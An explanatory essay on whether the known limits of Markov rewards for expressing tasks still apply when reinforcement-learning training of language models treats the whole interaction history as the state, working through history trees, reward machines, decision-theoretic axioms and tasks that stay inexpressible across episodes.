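# Do the limits of Markov reward matter when the state is the full interaction history?

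## Markov rewards, and how language models are trained on whole episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The designer therefore has to express the task through the reward.

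The reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. In 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at DeepMind, proved that no Markov reward can capture certain tasks. Since then reinforcement learning has become a standard stage in training large language models, where the "current situation" is normally the entire text so far. A Markov reward is much less limiting when the situation includes the past. How much of the 2021 result still applies in that setting depends on how state and task are defined, and on what it means for a reward to express a task.

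### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. An episode is one complete run, and a trajectory is the full sequence of what happened in it.

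Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates state, actions, reward and policy with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy, though perhaps not the best, is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise.

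Suppose the room starts cold and the first four rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1. The return is their sum, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return over these four steps is 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. With γ = 1 (no discounting), it is 2. The value of a policy is its average return from a given state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

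The thermostat's reward is Markov, meaning that it is a function of the current state, the current action and perhaps the next state. Suppose the owner also wants the heater to switch on no more than three times an hour. The temperature does not show how often the heater has already switched on, so no Markov reward over temperatures can penalize the fourth time but not the first three. Adding that count to the state makes the reward Markov. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. That reward is non-Markov if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on the choice of state.

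Many researchers have assumed that rewards are enough to express any goal. Richard Sutton's version, the reward hypothesis, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, rather than a yes or no answer.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

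In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward alone. They assumed a finite environment whose states and actions are already fixed.

The answer depends on what counts as a task, and they considered three kinds.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The designer marks some deterministic policies as acceptable. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the start state and every other policy falls short. In a looser version the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
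- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks policies, possibly leaving some pairs unranked, and the values must come out in the same order.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and the returns must match. This allows for tasks such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

They prove in Theorem 4.1 that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses. A small example is enough to prove this. The environment has two states and two actions, *a* and *b*, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Choosing *a* in the first state and *b* in the second is acceptable, and so is the reverse.

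For trajectories, let the reward in the first state be *p* for action *a* and *q* for action *b*, and let the reward in the second state be *r* for *a* and *s* for *b*. The acceptable trajectories return p + γs and q + γr, and the unacceptable ones return p + γr and q + γs. Both pairs sum to p + q + γ(r + s), so the acceptable trajectories cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The right reward for the second action depends on the first action, which a Markov reward over these states cannot take into account.

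For policies, the reason is more general. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of every policy that takes only permitted actions, with the permitted actions listed separately for each state. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other makes that set optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same optimal action values, so a policy that combines choices from several of them is also optimal.

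It follows that a Markov reward can single out any deterministic policy, with one exception that Abel and colleagues point out. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they have the same value from the start, so no reward can separate them. The more interesting problem arises when several policies are acceptable and the choice in one state has to match the choice in another.

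In the two-state example, Markov reward also cannot express the looser version of the first kind of task, which does not require the acceptable policies to tie. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of its coordinates, with the rewards as weights. A Markov reward with a cut-off can therefore separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if the region spanned by the acceptable points (their convex hull) does not touch the region spanned by the unacceptable ones. When the actions don't affect which state comes next, the two acceptable policies have the same midpoint as the two unacceptable ones, so the regions touch and no such reward exists.

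A more familiar example from Abel and colleagues is a robot on a grid whose task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up, and always down. The state is the robot's position (x, y). In a cell in the middle of the grid, the robot should keep going right if it arrived moving right, and up if it arrived moving up. But the state is the same in both cases, so a Markov reward has to give the same reward for the same action. If it makes both "right" and "up" optimal in that cell, then switching from one direction to the other is also optimal.

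This argument needs a cell that two straight walks can both pass through, which happens when the robot may start anywhere. If the robot always starts from the same cell and every move succeeds, straight walks in different directions share only that cell. A Markov reward can then favour straight walks, and the task fails only because of the cells the robot never visits. A blog post about the paper by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), under the same title, gives a cleaner example, in which the robot must go all the way around a central obstacle, clockwise or counterclockwise. Both loops pass through the same cells, so a reward that makes both loops optimal also makes it optimal to move back and forth between two neighbouring cells and never finish a lap.

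Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express the two-state task, even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or the transition function. They also construct two environments and a task that a reward can express in each environment separately, but that no single reward can express in both. The same action keeps the agent where it is in one environment and moves it away in the other. Their proof of this second result assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

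### How common the failures are

A counterexample shows that failures exist, but not how often they occur. To estimate their frequency, Abel and colleagues first built an algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward or reports that there is none. Values are weighted sums of rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can solve a system of such inequalities in polynomial time.

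They then ran the algorithm on random tasks. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a Markov reward could express. By default, each set contained two policies, and the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a random transition function. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the sets, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

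The share of tasks that a Markov reward could express was below one in nearly all cases. It was higher under the looser criterion than under the strict one, and fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just manufactured corner cases, but warn that these trends may not hold in other environments.

A proof in the same paper gives a reason to expect low shares. If a Markov reward can express a set of acceptable policies, one can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. A set of two policies can therefore be expressed only if the two differ in a single state, and most random pairs over four states differ in more than one. The experiment is good evidence that Markov rewards can express only some conceivable tasks, but weak evidence about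 the tasks people want done, because people don't choose those by drawing policies at random.

### Why the 2021 paper left history out

The obvious reply to all of these examples is to let the reward depend on the past. Abel and colleagues anticipated this reply and gave several reasons for not pursuing it. They observe that researchers in computer science, psychology, biology and economics typically treat reward as a measure of the *immediate* worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel. Markov rewards are also the standard in reinforcement learning, so it is useful to know when they are inadequate and a designer needs something else.

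They also doubted that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of a thousand tokens.

In an appendix, they asked whether the state space must also change to keep the process Markov if the reward may depend on history. They left this question open and took the environment as given. They also assumed deterministic policies and explicitly ignored the role of reward in the learning process. Their theorem is about which rewards exist, so an agent might still fail to learn from a reward that expresses its task perfectly.

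### Training a language model on finished episodes

Under the usual formal treatment of language-model training, the answer to the appendix question is yes. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives this treatment in full. The first state is the prompt. The action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so each later state is the prompt plus all tokens so far. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token. The reward for that last step is a grader's score for the completed response. Every earlier step earns 0, and there is no discounting.

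If the prompt is "What is 17 times 3?" and, for simplicity, the model writes one digit per token, the states are the prompt, then the prompt followed by "5", then the prompt followed by "51". When the model ends its answer there, the grader compares it with the correct answer and gives a reward of 1. Since this is the only nonzero reward and γ is 1, the return of the episode equals the grader's score.

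The grader can be almost anything that turns a finished episode into a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is a check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running tests on code. Training also commonly includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when this stage of training began. Lambert explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting too far as it optimizes a score that at best approximates what the designer wants.

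The reward in this set-up is still formally Markov because it depends only on the current state and action. But the last state is the whole text, so a grader that scores it can take into account everything the model wrote. A grid robot could likewise earn a Markov reward for walking straight if its state listed all its moves so far.

Researchers differ in what they count as one action when describing the same training. Lambert describes the usual view of human-feedback training, in which the entire response is a single action. The token-level version above is common in work on mathematical reasoning. For example, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) assumes deterministic transitions, a fully observable state and a reward that is nonzero only at the outcome. For agents that browse the web, run code or call other tools, Zhang's survey *From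 Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a turn-level version, in which one action is everything the model writes before the environment responds.

| | Whole response | Token level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens so far | The conversation so far, retrieved material and an environment that the model sees only in part |
| Action | The complete response | The next token | The complete output of one turn |
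| After the action | The episode ends | The token joins the text, with no randomness | A tool, website or user responds, often unpredictably |
| Score | Once, for the response | Once, at the end token | Once, when the task succeeds or fails |
| Typical length | One action | About 500 to over 30,000 tokens | 10 to over 100 turns |

The turn-level and token-level versions differ in the size of their steps and also in how much of the situation the agent can observe. When a model works through an algebra problem in a single response, the text so far contains everything relevant to the situation. When an agent edits files on a server, the server has contents that the agent may never have looked at. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which there is a true state but the agent receives only observations of it. The agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done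 so far in order, is a complete record of its own experience but an incomplete record of the world. The context, which is the text the model reads when it chooses a token, may hold even less if part of the history has been dropped or summarized.

The episodes are also much longer. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged roughly 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. In one set-up for fixing bugs in real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, and each episode received a single score.

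Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to turn that score into training updates. *OR Else* (2026) describes the method, which samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's mean score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the resulting number, so training makes all the tokens of an above-average response more likely and all the tokens of a below-average response less likely.

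### Three claims to test

The counterexamples of Abel and colleagues depend on two different pasts leading to the same state, which cannot happen when the state is the whole history. The limits might therefore disappear, in which case the 2021 theorem would still be true but no longer relevant to language models.

A more cautious claim is that some limits remain even when the state is the full interaction history. A score for a finished episode can depend on everything in that episode, but a designer may care about something that no single episode contains, and a longer memory doesn't help with that. This claim and the first are both about what rewards can express, so proofs can show which is correct.

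The remaining claim is that using the full history as the state shifts the practical difficulty from expressing tasks to learning and grading them. An agent that treats every history as a new state hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it may be hard for it to learn from experience at all. A single reward at the end of 131,000 tokens gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. A grader that can score anything in the episode can also score the wrong thing. Testing this claim requires learning theory, controlled experiments, and evidence of what has gone wrong in trained and deployed systems, because proofs about which tasks are expressible cannot settle it.

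## What becomes expressible when the state is the whole history

If each state is the agent's whole history so far (a history state), a Markov reward can now express both the two-state task and the straight-walking robot's task. More generally, a designer can turn any scoring of finished episodes into a Markov reward over history states.

### The history tree

The construction assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, that finitely many observations can follow each action, and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

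1. Draw one node for the start of the episode.
2. From each unfinished history, draw a branch for every action the agent could take and every observation that could follow. Each branch leads to a new node, which is the old history plus that action and observation.
3. Give each branch the probability that the environment produces that observation after that history and action.
4. Give each finished trajectory τ a number U(τ), its utility. Pay U(τ) on the step that reaches the end of that trajectory, and pay 0 on every other step.

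The result is a Markov decision process whose states are the nodes of a tree. The probability of the next node depends only on the current node and the action, because each node contains the whole past. The reward is Markov for the same reason. Only one path leads to each leaf, so with no discounting the return of an episode is U(τ). A discount factor γ multiplies the last reward of an n-step episode by γⁿ⁻¹, and the designer can cancel this by setting that reward to U(τ)/γⁿ⁻¹. This is possible because the history determines n.

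A designer can express a ranking of trajectories by numbering them from worst to best, giving tied trajectories the same number, and using those numbers as U. If some pairs are unranked, the designer can use any complete ranking consistent with the rest. A Markov reward over history states can express every such ranking, whereas Abel and colleagues proved that one over fixed states can't. In the two-state task, for example, the designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of "*a* then *b*" and "*b* then *a*", and 0 at the end of the other two trajectories.

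Training a language model on a grader's final score already has this form. Each possible token is a branch, and the grader supplies U.

A grader may also see more than the agent does, such as files on a server that the agent never opened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling and colleagues, allows for this by giving the designer a separate stream of observations. When the state is the full history, the designer can set the reward to the average score over everything hidden, given what the agent has seen and done. For a given history, this average is the same under every policy, because a policy chooses actions from the history alone. Using the average therefore leaves each policy's expected score unchanged.

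The construction needs the whole history. If the agent's context no longer includes its first action in the two-state task, the two pasts look the same again and the original problem returns.

### The straight walk in numbers

Suppose the robot that should always move in the same direction makes three moves on a large grid where every move succeeds. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 trajectories from a given starting cell, and the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 nodes. Let U be 1 for the four straight trajectories and 0 for the other 60.

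Two robots that reach the same cell after two moves, one by moving right and the other by moving up, are at different nodes. If both move right next, the first can therefore earn 1 and the second 0.

The value of a policy is then the probability that it walks straight. A policy that picks every move at random has a value of 4/64, or about 0.06. One that repeats its previous move with probability 0.9 has a value of 0.81, and one that always repeats it has a value of 1, whichever direction it starts in.

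The designer doesn't have to wait until the end to pay. Extend U to unfinished histories in any way at all, and pay the change in U at each step:

r = U(new history) − U(old history)

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving U(finished trajectory) − U(start). U(start) is the same for every trajectory from that start, so it doesn't affect which policy is better. The table shows three ways to reward the straight walk. In the third column, U rises by a third with each straight move, and in the fourth, U is 1 from the start. In both, U falls to 0 at the first turn.

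| Moves | Paid at the end | Paid for progress | Charged for the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (total 1) | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Right, right, up | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | ⅓, ⅓, −⅔ (total 0) | 0, 0, −1 (total −1) |
| Right, up, up | 0, 0, 0 (total 0) | ⅓, −⅓, 0 (total 0) | 0, −1, 0 (total −1) |

All three rewards give a straight walk exactly 1 more than any other walk, so they express the same task. They differ in when the agent finds out that something went wrong, which affects learning but not what a reward can express.

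The stepwise reward is a case of potential-based shaping, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) takes from earlier work by Ng and others. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward, which leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Adding this term to the reward at the end gives the stepwise reward when γ is 1, Φ is U on unfinished histories, and Φ is 0 once the episode is over.

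### Policies that still tie

The tree captures how the robot behaves, but it can't single out an exact set of policies. In the three-move example, a deterministic policy specifies a move at each of 21 nodes, so there are 4²¹ such policies, or about 4.4 trillion. An optimal policy may choose any first move and must then repeat it twice. It never reaches the other 18 nodes, so its choices there don't affect its value. This leaves 4¹⁹ optimal policies, about 275 billion, which produce only four different walks.

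Some of these policies would change direction immediately if the robot were on a different path. A designer who wants only the four policies that choose the same direction after every possible history can't separate them from the rest. The same exception exists with ordinary states, but it is far more common on a tree, where one wrong move leads to a branch that a deterministic policy would otherwise never visit. On a grid, the robot may return to the same cell by many routes.

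Bowling and colleagues don't consider this a failure of reward, because they define a goal as a preference over what happens, so two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities are equally good by assumption. This assumption is reasonable as long as nothing else can move the agent onto an unvisited branch. If a user might edit earlier parts of a conversation, or a motor might slip, the environment should include those events. Once they have nonzero probability, the agent sometimes reaches the affected histories, and a suitable U can reward the right choice there.

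The designer could instead require a policy to be optimal from every history, not only from the start. A reward of 0 for the wanted action and −1 for any other then singles out one policy completely. No reward can isolate the four constant-direction policies as a set, however. After a history such as "left, left", each direction is the choice of one of these policies, so all four actions must be optimal, which makes any mixture of the four policies optimal too. Abel and colleagues observe that the stricter requirement doesn't make the two-state task expressible over ordinary states either.

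### What the designer's preferences must satisfy

When the environment is random, a ranking of trajectories is not enough to rank policies. Suppose a designer ranks three trajectories as good, fair and bad. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 respect that ranking, and so do utilities of 10, 2 and 1. A policy that always produces the fair trajectory has an expected utility of 2 in both cases. A policy with an even chance of the good or bad trajectory has an expected utility of 2 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The designer therefore needs preferences over gambles between trajectories, and the utilities have to match those preferences.

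The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a foundation of decision theory, gives the exact conditions under which such utilities exist. There are four of them, known as axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third gamble doesn't change which of them the designer prefers.
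- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose average ranks every gamble as the designer does. Bowling and colleagues point out that the stepwise reward then follows with no further assumption. But computing that reward can require a complete memory of the history, which an agent or observer with limited resources may not have. So they also asked when a reward can depend only on the latest transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it.

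That takes a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a transition, let A and B be two possible continuations, and write t·A for t followed by A. In terms of utilities, the axiom is:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. Putting the same experience in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. The original version avoids utilities by requiring the designer to be indifferent between two gambles. One yields t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the other yields t·B with that probability and A otherwise. If γ(t) is 1, the designer doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories t delays.

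The two-state task breaks this axiom. After *a* in the first state, continuing with *b* must be better than continuing with *a*. Since γ(t) can't be negative, this requires u(*b*) > u(*a*) for the continuations on their own. After *b* in the first state, the preference reverses, which requires u(*a*) > u(*b*).

Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t), depending only on the transition, such that

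u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. The proof is brief. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. Taking B in the axiom to be the empty history then gives the formula. In the other direction, the formula makes u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equal to r(t) for every h, and rearranging this gives back the axiom.

With history states, temporal γ-indifference no longer excludes anything. Each transition can carry the entire history before it, and its reward can be the change in the designer's utility. Every sequence of these transitions is then assigned a utility equal to the sum of its rewards, including sequences that could never occur because their recorded pasts contradict each other. These utilities have the form r(t) + γ(t)u(h) with γ(t) = 1, so they satisfy the fifth axiom. On every sequence that can occur, the sum telescopes to the designer's original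 utility, so the resulting preferences match the designer's. In the two-state task, the contradiction disappears because "*b* after *a*" and "*b* after *b*" are now different continuations.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which including more of the history in the state lets a Markov reward express a goal it otherwise couldn't. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A designer who penalizes variance heavily enough wants the agent to choose the other value, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward leads to this behaviour if the state omits the first reward, but one does if the state includes it.

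The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still apply, because maximizing the average of any number satisfies all of them, however much history that number depends on. The axioms limit which preferences can be expressed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that completeness rules out incomparable values and independence rules out some attitudes to risk.

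### When a small memory is enough

Most tasks don't need the whole history, and researchers in automated planning were looking for ways to store less of it long before the 2021 theorem. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), defined rewards directly on histories, including the reward for bringing coffee only on request. They wrote such rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since". To reward only the first delivery after a request, the formula has to express that the robot is delivering coffee now and that, as of the previous step, it had made no delivery since the request.

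Their algorithm turns such a process into an ordinary Markov decision process. It works backwards from each formula to find what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now, and attaches those facts to the states as labels. A policy for the labelled process has the same value in the original, so an optimal policy for either process gives one for the other.

Bacchus and colleagues also considered using the full history as the state. They called this a trivial solution and observed that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Their method can need far fewer states. In one example, two facts, P and Q, give four basic states, and the agent earns a reward if Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Twelve labelled states are enough for an episode of any length, whereas there are more than a million histories of ten basic states if any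 state can follow any other. But some tasks need a large memory whatever the method. To reward the agent whenever P was true exactly n steps ago, the state must record whether P was true at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ combinations.

Building the smaller process also takes computation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) compares several translations. The 1996 method can produce the smallest possible process, but only after computationally intensive preparation. A 1997 method by the same researchers is quick but crude, and suits planners that can ignore irrelevant detail. Thiébaux and colleagues instead built states during the search for a good policy, so the planner never built parts of the process it didn't need to visit.

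The modern version of this idea is the reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues define as a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them. At each step, a labelling function identifies which relevant events have just occurred, such as reaching the coffee machine, and these events determine the machine's next memory state and the reward for that step. In their example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to another when the robot picks up coffee, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The reward is Markov over pairs of a position and a memory state, though not over positions alone.

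For the straight walk, six memory states are enough: one for "not yet moved", one for each direction and one for "has turned". The machine gives a penalty of 1 at the first turn, as in the last column of the table. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, combining the memory states with the robot's position gives at most 60,000 states for walks of any length, whereas a robot in the middle of the grid has more than 10¹⁸ possible walks of thirty moves.

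A reward machine can express a task if a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart the histories that deserve different rewards. Regular expressions are patterns that a program can check with a fixed amount of memory, and they cover sequences, loops, conditions and safety rules. They can also count up to a fixed limit, so a machine can enforce the rule that a heater may switch on at most three times an hour. But if a robot may borrow any number of tools, no finite machine can check that it returned exactly as many as it borrowed. A reward based on the full history can depend on whether the numbers match, because the history contains every loan and return. If episodes have a maximum length, the count has a maximum too and a finite machine exists, but its size grows with that length.

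Some tasks are beyond any finite machine but require storing only one extra number. One example is adding up the goals of two people who discount the future at different rates, say 0.9 and 0.5 per step. The total satisfies the first four axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* but not temporal γ-indifference, because no single discount factor fits both people. With an overall discount factor of 0.9, the second person's rewards need a further weight of (0.5/0.9)ⁿ after n steps, which is 0.56 after one step and 0.05 after five. This weight takes infinitely many values, but an agent can update it with one multiplication per step. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives the general rule, which stores one number per objective instead of the full history.

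One can even infer the necessary memory from an agent's behaviour. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) observe that if an agent acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. They assume that the environment is known, the agent's choice probabilities after each history are available, and the reward machine has at most u memory states. They prove that a machine that fits the agent's behaviour after all histories of up to |S| × u² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states, also fits it after all longer ones. For 100 environment states and six memory states, that is 3,600 steps.

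### When episodes never end

If an episode never ends, there is no final step at which to give U as a reward. The stepwise reward still works for every finite history, but its sum may grow without bound or keep fluctuating. Bowling and colleagues therefore prefer one policy to another if, from some length onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good as the other's. This covers goals about long-run averages. If one policy averages a reward of 2 per step and another averages 1.9, the first one's total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But if the two totals keep overtaking each other, this definition does not rank the policies, even when the designer can rank every pair of finite histories.

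Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite as long as the rewards are bounded, but it also limits how much the distant future can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the sum. In a finite episode, the designer can cancel the discount by making later rewards larger, but in an endless one those rewards would have to grow without limit.

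For example, a designer may want a robot to return to its charger infinitely often. If one run does this and another matches it for n steps but never visits the charger afterwards, the difference between their discounted returns shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same is true of a run that never charges and one that matches it for n steps, then starts charging regularly. So no bounded, discounted reward can rank every run that keeps returning to the charger forever above every run that doesn't, even if the reward depends on the whole history. A reward of 1 per visit does make the robot keep going back, but it also ranks frequent visits above rare ones, which the designer didn't ask for.

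When episodes never end, a small memory works better than a complete history. A reward machine can provide this memory if it has no final state. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two environment states, in which the agent earns a reward only the first time a certain fact becomes true. Adding one bit to record whether this has happened gives an equivalent process with four states. If each state were a complete history, the same task would need infinitely many states, and the agent would never visit the same one twice.

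## What stays inexpressible even with the whole history

When the state is the full history, a designer can give each finished episode any score. But in training, a policy's value is still its average score, so some rankings of policies can't be expressed.

Let P(τ) be the probability that a policy produces the trajectory τ. The policy's expected score is

J(policy) = Σ P(τ) × U(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. P(τ) depends on the policy and the environment, and U(τ) depends only on the trajectory. J is therefore linear in the trajectory probabilities. If a policy produces every trajectory with a probability halfway between those of two other policies, its expected score is halfway between theirs. No choice of U can place it above both or below both.

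### A task that spans two prompts

Suppose a language model receives prompt x or y with equal probability and answers A or B. The task is to answer A to exactly one of the prompts. AB denotes the policy that answers A to x and B to y, and likewise for the other policies. AB and BA are acceptable, but AA and BB are not.

Each episode contains one prompt and one answer, so the designer has four scores to choose:

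- J(AB) = ½U(x, A) + ½U(y, B)
- J(BA) = ½U(x, B) + ½U(y, A)
- J(AA) = ½U(x, A) + ½U(y, A)
- J(BB) = ½U(x, B) + ½U(y, B)

The first two lines add up to half the sum of all four scores, and so do the last two. Hence

J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB)

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are equal, so no U expresses the task. Unequal prompt probabilities don't change this, because each side still contains both scores for x and both scores for y with the same weights.

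The arithmetic is the same as in the two-state task, but more memory no longer solves the problem, because the model's whole history when it answers y is the prompt y, and no episode contains both answers.

Skalse and Abate's result about lists of permitted actions leads to the same conclusion when the states are histories. If AB and BA are both optimal, both answers must be permitted after x and after y, so AA and BB are optimal too.

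A designer who is happy with either acceptable policy can pick one, for example by rewarding A after x and B after y. The limit matters when the designer can't pick. For example, a company may want a model to make the same decision about two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, without knowing which decision is right. The acceptable policies are AA and BB, and the same equation rules the task out. If the company knew the right decision, rewarding it would also make the model consistent.

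### Judging each episode or judging the average

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

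One of the 17 formalisms assigns each trajectory a number and ranks policies by the average of that number, as a reward over history states does. It can express six of the others, including Markov rewards, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run averages. It cannot express the remaining ten.

The rankings a designer can express depend on whether they apply a nonlinear function f to the return G of each episode or to the average return. Applying f to each return and then averaging gives E[f(G)], which Subramani and colleagues prove is exactly as expressive as scoring trajectories. Their proof lets f be any function, however erratic, and they acknowledge that computers with finite precision couldn't always use such a function. Averaging first and then applying f gives f(E[G]), which allows rankings that no score for trajectories can produce.

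One example is a single choice between A and B. The designer wants the policy to choose A at least half the time and considers all such policies equally good. Always choosing A must be better than always choosing B, so U(A) > U(B). But always choosing A must also tie with a fair coin flip, so U(A) = ½U(A) + ½U(B), which implies U(A) = U(B), a contradiction. Using the full history as the state doesn't help, because there is only one decision and therefore no past to record.

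Many goals come in both versions:

| Goal | Judged within an episode | Judged across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gives the same answer when a user repeats a question | Gives the same answer to two users |
| Variety | Suggests five different titles in one response | Suggests different titles to different users |
| A limit on refusals | Refuses at most once per conversation | Refuses in at most 1% of conversations |
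| Balance between two aims | Raises the lower of the two scores in each episode | Raises the lower of the two average scores |

A score for finished episodes can express everything in the middle column, but it cannot, in general, express any of the rankings in the right-hand column.

The main results of Subramani and colleagues concern policies that depend only on the current state. An appendix considers policies that can also use the history. All the negative results carry over, because a formalism that can't rank the simpler policies correctly can't rank a larger set that includes them. Many of the positive results carry over, but not all. A reward machine can distinguish two history-dependent policies whose average transition frequencies (discounted over time) are identical, but an objective defined on those frequencies can't. The paper's comparison of formalisms for history-dependent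 policies is therefore incomplete.

That appendix lets policies remember the past but keeps the original states. With history states and finite episodes, the problem with frequencies disappears. The agent visits each node of the history tree at most once, so the frequencies determine the probability of each trajectory. The ten failures of trajectory scores remain, because each of those formalisms can produce a ranking that trajectory scores can't, even when the agent makes only one choice.

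### Required randomness

Skalse and Abate give playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability as an example of a policy that can't be uniquely optimal. If the three moves have equal expected scores, every way of mixing them is optimal. If the scores differ, an optimal policy never plays the worst move.

Memory doesn't help with a single game. Over an episode of 300 games, U could reward the agent for playing each move 100 times, but a fixed rotation would also earn that reward, and an opponent could easily predict it. For any fixed environment with finite episodes, some deterministic policy over histories is optimal. An unpredictable policy can do better than the best deterministic one only if the opponent adapts to the policy between episodes, and then the environment isn't fixed.

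Subramani and colleagues prove a related result about entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. Suppose two actions have equal rewards and the objective penalizes entropy. Then the two deterministic policies tie, and every mixture of them ranks lower. No score for trajectories can produce this ranking, because the value of a mixture must lie between the values of the two policies. For the same reason, no such score can rank every mixture above both.

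### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may prefer the first. Economists often model this preference with a concave function, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. With the square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

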